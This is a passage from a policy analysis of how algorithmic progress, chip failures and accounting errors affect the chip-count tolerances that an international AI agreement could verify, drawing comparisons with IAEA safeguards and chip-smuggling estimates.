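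Better data, by contrast, may help small training runs more than large ones. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they make a factor of about 44, or 1.9 a year. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering of data matters less for large models, which have more capacity to spare. If so, a project forced into smaller runs would gain more from good data than frontier developers do, and it could copy a data set as easily as an algorithm.

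Estimates that include post-training are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 and tracks the least compute used to train a model to each level of capability. That minimum fell 16-fold a year by one way of averaging and 60-fold by another. At 60-fold, a training run that required 32,000 chips would require about nine two years later. This is close to the right measure for setting a tolerance, because a covert project would often be trying to match an existing capability. However, it may overstate progress, because it doesn't count the compute behind a larger model whose outputs were used to train a smaller one, and because developers tune their models to popular benchmarks. MIRI forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

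| Yearly gain (g) | Basis | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 21,000 | 14,000 | 4,200 | 550 |
| 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 scale | 15,000 | 7,300 | 780 | 19 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 11,000 | 3,600 | 130 | less than 1 |
| 20 | MIRI's forecast | 1,600 | 80 | less than 1 | less than 1 |

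For a field without restrictions, 3 is probably too low once post-training counts, and possibly a little high for pretraining alone.

AI companies may be improving their algorithms faster than the public record shows. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year and guesses how companies arrive at such figures. In his made-up example, a company trains a new model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and last year's algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match it, a gain of 3.3 times. If the company instead runs the new algorithms on last year's compute of 10^25 FLOP, the old ones would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times. The lower figure is the right one for a covert project that can't add chips. Davidson thinks the difference is small in practice because companies probably make the comparison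 every few months, before their compute has grown much.

### Prices and pretraining loss

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of g: Epoch AI's halving time of eight months, a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of about fourfold a year, and a price study's figure of about threefold. They agree less than they seem to, because the first reflects the compute needed to train models and the third reflects the cost of running them.

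Epoch AI's latest measurements show that the price of running models has fallen much faster than that. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a science exam on which OpenAI's o3 scored 75% in January 2025 at 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents a question.

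Negotiators shouldn't put the 13-fold annual fall in the price of running a model into a formula for training. A developer can cut that price by making the model smaller, even if training the smaller model takes more compute, or by accepting a lower profit. Part of the fall comes from hardware. Roodman and Bye find that AI got cheaper six times as fast as compute did, which implies that the price of compute fell about 1.5-fold a year. Cheaper chips don't help a covert project if inspectors track every new one, and counting in H100e already adjusts for speed.

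One reader of Plan A seems to have combined the two trends. The reader assumed that hardware and software each improve 100- to 1,000-fold a decade. At that rate, a five-year pause would cut the cost of a billion-dollar AI system to between $1 million and $10 million for anyone outside the controls. An agreement that controls new chips removes most of the hardware improvement. The software improvement alone gives a g of 1.6 to 2.

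The price trend matters for the other dangerous activities because it affects how many AI researchers or hacking agents a hidden chip can run. Excluding the part due to hardware, the price falls about 8.5-fold a year. If that decline came entirely from more efficient models, the 1,000 to 2,500 H100e needed for a large cyber campaign would fall to 14 to 35 H100e after two years.

Pretraining loss is harder still to translate into chips. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of 13 of the company's models on a fixed set of its own code (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). In a METR analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). But loss falls both when a company uses more compute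 and when it uses compute better, so the faster fall doesn't mean that g has risen sevenfold.

The faster pace may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the sudden fall is two years of ordinary research arriving at once, followed by larger runs. This seems plausible, but even if the fall is spread over those two years as well, it averages about 0.06 a year, nearly three times the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when most of OpenAI's progress came from post-training, so a negotiator who watched only this curve would have thought little was happening for almost three years.

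### What an agreement would change

Every estimate so far describes a field in which thousands of researchers compete without restriction. An agreement would slow them only once it was in force. If that took one to two years, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assumed for its draft, and algorithms improved threefold a year, the significant quantity would already have fallen from 32,000 chips to 11,000 after one year or 3,600 after two.

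A covert project could ignore the draft's research ban and list of approved techniques and do its own research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts that it would be gambling on such research not getting far enough. It also expects the ban to be harder to verify if AI systems that can do AI research become widespread.

One of Plan A's authors imagined a covert project achieving a 10- to 100-fold gain during a ten-year shutdown. That corresponds to a g of 1.26 to 1.58, so 1.5 is a fairly cautious assumption for a well-enforced halt.

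Restricting compute might slow algorithmic research even if the research itself isn't banned. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growth in computing budgets, about fourfold a year, may explain much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress. A method that only works well at large scale can look unremarkable in a small test, so researchers without large runs might never notice it. For this reason, one commenter on Plan A would restrict the supply of chips instead of trying to stop algorithmic progress, and thought that this alone would often gain 15 to 30 years. The evidence from companies is less encouraging. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson notes that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without running into a shortage of compute, although he thinks a shortage could still slow progress later.

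Permitted research can also leak to a covert project. Suppose the project's own work gives a g of 1.26, and permitted research elsewhere gives a g of 2. With no leakage, a significant quantity of 32,000 chips falls to 3,200 after ten years. If half of the outside progress (on a logarithmic scale) reaches the project, it falls to 100. If all of it does, as it might under Plan A's rule that companies publish their research, it falls to three. Publication rules could therefore matter more than anything the project discovers itself, unless most published advances work only at a scale the project can't reach. Publication is also hard to reverse, because a government can't withdraw a published algorithm the way it can lower a tolerance that turns out to be too high.

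### Whether hidden chips wear out first

Chip failures help the inspectors. If half of the hidden chips fail within five years, the stock shrinks by a factor of 1.15 a year, and the project gets closer to its goal only if its algorithms improve faster than that. At g = 3, a project that hides 3,200 H100e, a tenth of what it needs at the start, could do the run after 2.1 years if no chips failed. Failures would delay this only to 2.4 years. At g = 1.5, they would delay it from 5.7 years to 8.7.

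If nine in ten chips fail within five years, the stock shrinks 1.6-fold a year, and at g = 1.5 the project never has enough compute. Chip failures can therefore protect an agreement that already holds back algorithmic progress, but they give almost no protection to one that doesn't. A project could also store some of its chips unused until its algorithms were good enough. A working H100 does as much arithmetic in its eighth year as in its first, so under an absolute standard it hardly matters that newer chips are faster and more energy-efficient.

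### How the two standards drift apart

An absolute tolerance has to fall by a factor of g every year. A catch-up tolerance depends on how many chips the permitted developers have and how fast they may advance. It stays level if new algorithms help those developers and the covert project equally, and it grows if the developers add chips. If they have 10 million H100e doing research at a tenth of the racing pace, the catch-up tolerance starts at 100,000 H100e. If that research compute doubles every year, the tolerance reaches 3.2 million H100e after five years. Over the same period, an absolute tolerance that starts at 32,000 H100e and shrinks threefold a year falls to 130.

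The absolute tolerance will therefore eventually be lower than the catch-up tolerance, unless the permitted frontier stops advancing. If the danger begins only with a run twenty times the size of GPT-6 Astra's, the catch-up tolerance starts out slightly lower under Plan A's assumptions for 2029. Even then, at g = 3, the absolute tolerance becomes the lower one within about three months.

### Revising the number

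The IAEA has kept its significant quantity for plutonium at 8 kg for decades despite technical criticism, so relying on the parties to agree to each reduction on time would be unwise. The MIRI draft lets them change its thresholds as needed, but a state that benefits from a loose tolerance has an incentive to delay. The agreement could instead lower the tolerance automatically each year unless all parties agree that algorithmic progress has been slower than expected.

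Someone would then have to measure g. Each year inspectors could train a model with the best methods they know and a fixed amount of compute, then calculate how much compute the methods from the agreement's first year would have needed to match it. The result can depend heavily on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that modern mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, appear to gain about 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

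Pachocki wants developers to adopt pretraining loss as a shared measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the proposal on Anthropic's behalf but points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The omission can matter a lot. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Inspectors would therefore need to test models after post-training too. They would still miss secret algorithms and those that only work at a larger scale than the test.

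A yearly schedule also assumes smooth progress, whereas Gundlach and colleagues find that most of the gains came from a few large jumps. They estimate that the Transformer improved efficiency by a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017. A similar discovery today would let about 420 chips do the work of 32,000. The agreement should therefore allow for emergency revisions, though these would only help if the discoverer disclosed the advance.

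Negotiators could instead build a margin into the first number. The MIRI draft's cap is a five-hundredth of Grok 4's training compute. A margin of that size lasts more than 15 years at g = 1.5, 5.7 years at g = 3, and only about two years at g = 20. A margin avoids repeated negotiations, but inspectors have to meet the strictest number from the first day, when their records are worst.

A third remedy is to limit how long the agreement has to last. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons why Plan A should achieve its purpose within a decade or two, and one is that agreements tend to collapse. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Under the formula, if inspectors could reliably notice a gap of 1,000 chips, a tolerance based on 32,000 would remain enforceable for about three years at g = 3 and between eight and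 nine at g = 1.5. To last ten years, the agreement would have to keep g below about 1.4.

### When dangerous training fits in a university

Astral Codex Ten argues that agreements between countries that don't trust each other become impossible once someone can train a dangerous AI on academic-grade hardware, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Marin's open model is a rough example of an academic-grade project, and training it takes about 160 H100e for 180 days. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of g = 3 each year, such a project could match Grok 4's capability after 4.8 years. At g = 1.5, it would take 13 years.

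Grok 4 didn't cause a catastrophe, so the dangerous run is presumably larger. But each tenfold increase in the compute needed adds only 2.1 years at g = 3, or 5.7 years at g = 1.5, before the requirement falls to a given number of chips. If superintelligence takes a thousand times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra did, the requirement falls to 160 chips after about 12 years at g = 3 and 32 years at g = 1.5.

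The claim is right about counting chips under an absolute standard, because an inspector who can't account for 160 chips can't rule out a run that needs only 160. By then the problem would also involve far more than two governments. The researcher Steven Byrnes expects that once someone develops a new, more efficient kind of AI, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch.

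An agreement about military advantage could still be possible, though. A state that trains a strong model on 160 chips can run only a few copies of it on them, while a rival with millions of counted chips can run vastly more. Inspectors could still usefully limit large hidden deployments, and spies or defectors might still expose a secret laboratory. All this helps little if a single copy of the model is dangerous. Governments that fear this would need either to have solved the alignment problem by then or to control the research itself, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

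## How small a gap chip accounting can detect

If better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous activity needs, that number will eventually be too small for inspectors to notice. How soon this happens depends partly on how accurately inspectors can count chips.

A tolerance smaller than the honest errors in a country's records causes frequent false alarms. Other governments might treat each alarm as a crisis, and the agreement probably wouldn't last. Or they might learn to ignore the alarms, and the tolerance in practice would be whatever size of gap made them act.

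Inspectors can catch a real diversion 95% of the time, while accusing an honest country in only 5% of checks, if the diversion is at least about 3.3 times the standard deviation of the honest errors. If that standard deviation is 10,000 chips, the smallest diversion they can detect this reliably is about 33,000 chips.

### A one per cent error in a plutonium plant

Nuclear inspectors have the same problem at plants that process material in bulk, as liquids or powders. *Unsafeguardable* lists enrichment, reprocessing and fuel manufacturing plants as the hardest for the IAEA to safeguard. Marvin Miller of MIT examined the problem in a 1990 paper that *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* calls seminal.

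In a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, measurement errors come to about 1% of throughput. For a large plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect from a year's accounts would be 3.3 times that, about 264 kg.

More frequent accounts help inspectors detect a sudden theft. With monthly accounts and the same percentage error, they could detect a loss of about 22 kg, still nearly three significant quantities. But operators can't empty the pipes every month, so inspectors have to estimate how much plutonium is inside a running plant. The IAEA Bulletin (1990) discussed new procedures for this and warned that automation might make the material less accessible to inspectors.

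The IAEA therefore also relies on containment and surveillance. Seals show whether someone has opened a container, cameras record material being moved, and inspectors are permanently on site at the largest plants. These measures can expose a theft far smaller than 264 kg, but they don't show how much material is missing. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production* still warns the agency not to neglect basic accounting in favour of integrated safeguards, which combine inspections with wider information about a country. The warning is relevant to chips too, because a camera in a declared data centre can't record chips that never arrived there.

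Chip inspectors have a large advantage because their errors don't build up with every batch. Most of the uncertainty is about chips sold before anyone was tracking them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors follow every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement begins.

### How many chips there are to count

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year and that the capacity of newly sold chips doubles every nine months, which is about 2.5-fold growth a year. Either rate implies roughly 50 million H100e by the end of 2026.

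This is an extrapolation from uncertain figures. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two, and its totals omit smaller manufacturers and include retired chips. Inspectors with access to manufacturers' own records could remove most of this error. But even a small percentage of output is now a large number of chips. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, so losing track of 1% of them would leave a gap of 20,000 H100e.

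Most of the world's AI compute has an obvious owner. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's view that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The other 1% would be about 500,000 H100e, more than the 386,000 that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates OpenAI had in total at the end of 2024.

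### What smuggling shows about sales records

American export controls are the best available test of how well sales records can locate chips that their owners want to hide. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, about 3% of the world's stock at the time, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggled compute in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increased it to allow for undiscovered smuggling, assuming that investigators had found about 25% of the total, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%. This gave 530,000 H100e. The second multiplies the number of sellers in the Chinese grey market by how much each one sells, and adds an allowance for chips that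 don't pass through them. This gave about 700,000 H100e.

The two results are close, which is somewhat reassuring, but each has a 90% interval spanning roughly a factor of ten. The combined interval is narrower partly because Epoch AI averaged the two estimates, and averaging reduces error only to the extent that their errors are independent. The assumed detection rate also matters a lot, and Epoch AI based it partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling.

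Earlier estimates were no more precise. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS considered these data patchy and probably unreliable. Overall, it estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000.

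C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, counted only chips that documents explicitly mention. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 chips, and it found 50 export shipments worth $13.4 million. At about $30,000 a chip, the purchases and shipments together come to roughly 500 chips, about a thousandth of the 466,000 that Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved. C4ADS searched only a limited set of records and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

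Comparing independent records can uncover much larger gaps. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to press reports, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites accounted for the equivalent of only about 86,000. The difference is about 111,000 H100e. Epoch AI's model allows that none of these chips may have been diverted, and customs figures can disagree for innocent reasons. Inspectors would often know the size of a gap but not its cause.

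An agreement might still account for some of the 660,000 smuggled H100e. Selling these chips inside China is legal, so their owners might well declare them if the Chinese government asked. But the estimate shows how poorly sales records locate chips without the destination country's help, and a country planning to cheat would be unlikely to help.

### What a state could divert

The AI Futures Project estimates that under Plan A, China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan's policies well and that China diverts compute competently, starting a year before the deal.

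The group's median is 1.5 million H100e, or 0.75% of the 200 million that its scenario assumes for the start of 2029. The table applies the same percentages to the smaller stocks of 2025 and 2026.

| World stock, H100e | 0.1% | 0.75% | 1.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million (end of 2025) | 20,000 | 150,000 | 280,000 |
| 50 million (end of 2026) | 50,000 | 375,000 | 700,000 |
| 200 million (Plan A, 2029) | 200,000 | 1.5 million | 2.8 million |

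The 500,000 H100e that China hides in the scenario is a third of the median, but the two figures are compatible. The median doesn't account for later discovery, and 500,000 would remain if inspectors found two-thirds of a median diversion. A cautious government might also choose to divert only 500,000, which is well within the 80% interval. Negotiators should plan for the median, because they can't assume that inspectors will find two-thirds of the hidden chips.

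They should also check whether the percentage is a share of China's compute or the world's. Astral Codex Ten applies Plan A's 98.5% tracing rate to China's own chips. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, or roughly 5 million H100e at the end of 2026, so the untraced 1.5% would be 75,000 H100e. But the AI Futures Project's range is a share of the whole world's compute, and 1.5% of that would be 750,000 H100e. The worldwide figure fits the group's other numbers better, since even the 500,000 H100e in its scenario would be about 2.5% of China's stock if China still had a tenth of the total in 2029.

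### How small a site inspectors can find

Inspectors can also look for the buildings where missing chips might be. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can mostly find sites with 10,000 H100e or more if nobody is trying to conceal them. Their main evidence comes from a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four of the smaller ones. They don't think inspectors can rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if a state tries to conceal it.

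Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The figure is also for the H100, which came out in 2022. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 1.6-fold yearly improvement in computing per watt. At that rate, chips two years newer than the H100 would provide about 26,000 H100e on 10 megawatts.

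Searching for smaller sites would mean checking many more buildings. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power about 100 H100s. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) concedes that groups of 16 H100s, the limit in its draft, are probably too small to monitor reliably.

### Which standards counting can serve

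The accuracy an agreement needs depends on which activity it is meant to prevent. The table below divides the number of chips each activity requires by 3.3 to get the largest acceptable standard deviation in a country's records, then expresses that as a share of the country's stock. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute, or 36 million H100e. The research figures assume that half of the world's 50 million H100e do AI research, that α is 0.5, and that the agreement must delay a covert project by ten years.

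| Activity | H100e | Accuracy needed in China | Accuracy needed in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, superintelligence a year away | 250,000 | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| A training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's | 64,000 | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| Automated research, superintelligence three months away | 16,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Heavy post-training | 3,500 | 0.02% | 0.003% |
| A cyber campaign against 10,000 networks | 1,000 | 0.006% | 0.0008% |
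| Repeating DeepSeek-R1's post-training | 34 | 0.0002% | 0.00003% |

A tolerance fixed as a number of chips is much harder for the United States to meet than for China, because the United States has seven times as many chips to account for. American negotiators would presumably prefer a percentage, and Chinese negotiators would object that the same percentage lets the United States leave seven times as many chips unaccounted for.

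Chip accounting alone can't support the last three rows. Even records accurate to 0.1% aren't accurate enough for the heavy post-training standard, and the problem gets worse as the stock grows. An honest country would exceed a threshold of 3,500 in 4% of checks when it had 2 million H100e, and in 24% when it had 5 million.

Very good records could meet the pretraining standard, at least in China, but a state that cheats competently could still evade it. Applied to the 2026 stock, the AI Futures Project's median estimate implies that China could divert 375,000 H100e, nearly six times what a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's takes. The diversion would be too small for such a run only near the bottom of the group's range, at 50,000 H100e. An agreement based on pretraining would therefore need other sources of information to back up the chip count.

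For automated research, the tolerance depends heavily on how far away superintelligence is when the agreement begins. If it were three years away, the tolerance would be about 2.3 million H100e, more than three times the top of the AI Futures Project's range for 2026. At one year, the tolerance would be 250,000, which is smaller than the median diversion, and at three months accounting alone would be no use.

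A catch-up standard is the easiest to enforce, because both the tolerance and the errors in the records grow with the world's stock of chips. If permitted developers advance at more than about a sixth of the racing pace, even a project with 700,000 H100e would fall behind them. If they advance at a tenth of the racing pace, the tolerance is 250,000 H100e, which is less than the median diversion.

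Absolute standards get harder to enforce each year that governments delay an agreement. If the chip stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the median diversion, 0.75% of the stock, will be about 940,000 H100e by the end of 2027. If algorithms improve threefold over the same year, matching GPT-6 Astra will take 21,000 H100e instead of 64,000. The median diversion would then be about 44 times the compute needed to match GPT-6 Astra, compared with six times now.

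After the agreement begins, inspectors can be much stricter about chips they have already registered. Suppose the first inventory leaves 300,000 H100e unexplained. Inspectors may never learn how many of those were scrapped, but they know the serial number of every chip they did find, so they would notice if 1,000 of the registered chips later disappeared. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect tracking from the factory to keep working at low thresholds, though they accept that losses in transit are more worrying when fewer chips are enough for a violation. An agreement could therefore tolerate a large gap in old chips but only a very small one in registered chips. This wouldn't expose a covert project that was already running, but it would make it hard for the project to grow or replace its failed chips.

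### What informants and intelligence can add

Chip accounting becomes less useful as the number of missing chips gets smaller, but an informant can expose a site with 100 chips as easily as one with 100,000. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes secure and anonymous channels for reporting secret AI projects. It also suggests that intelligence agencies interview researchers, examine financial records, and run sting operations to catch people willing to join such a project. Under its proposal, world leaders would publicly declare that taking part is a serious offence even when a superior orders it, which might make it easier for officials to refuse or inform.

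The chance of a leak depends mainly on how many people know. If each person has a 1% chance of talking in a given year, a project with 100 insiders has a 63% chance of being exposed that year, and a project with ten has a 10% chance. These odds are invented, but they show why leaks are an unreliable way to detect small projects. A project that automates its research needs few scientists, so it has few potential whistleblowers. Post-training an existing model may not take many people either. A large cyber campaign is easier to notice because its victims can report the attacks, although they may not be able to tell whose chips were used.

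Intelligence is also harder to use in a dispute than a chip count. A government that learns of a hidden site from a spy may not be able to show its evidence without exposing the spy. Scher and colleagues favour electricity data partly because it is less sensitive than most intelligence, so countries can more readily share it with international inspectors. They also propose that inspectors check samples of sales records, and they expect that even classified government programmes bought most of their chips through traceable channels.

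A gap in those records could give inspectors grounds to demand a visit without anyone revealing a secret source, and they could use intelligence to choose which building to visit. For this to work, the agreement would have to let them inspect sites that a country hasn't declared. It would also have to let them act on a suspicion, because the AI Futures Project estimates that a state could divert hundreds of thousands of chips without leaving unambiguous proof.
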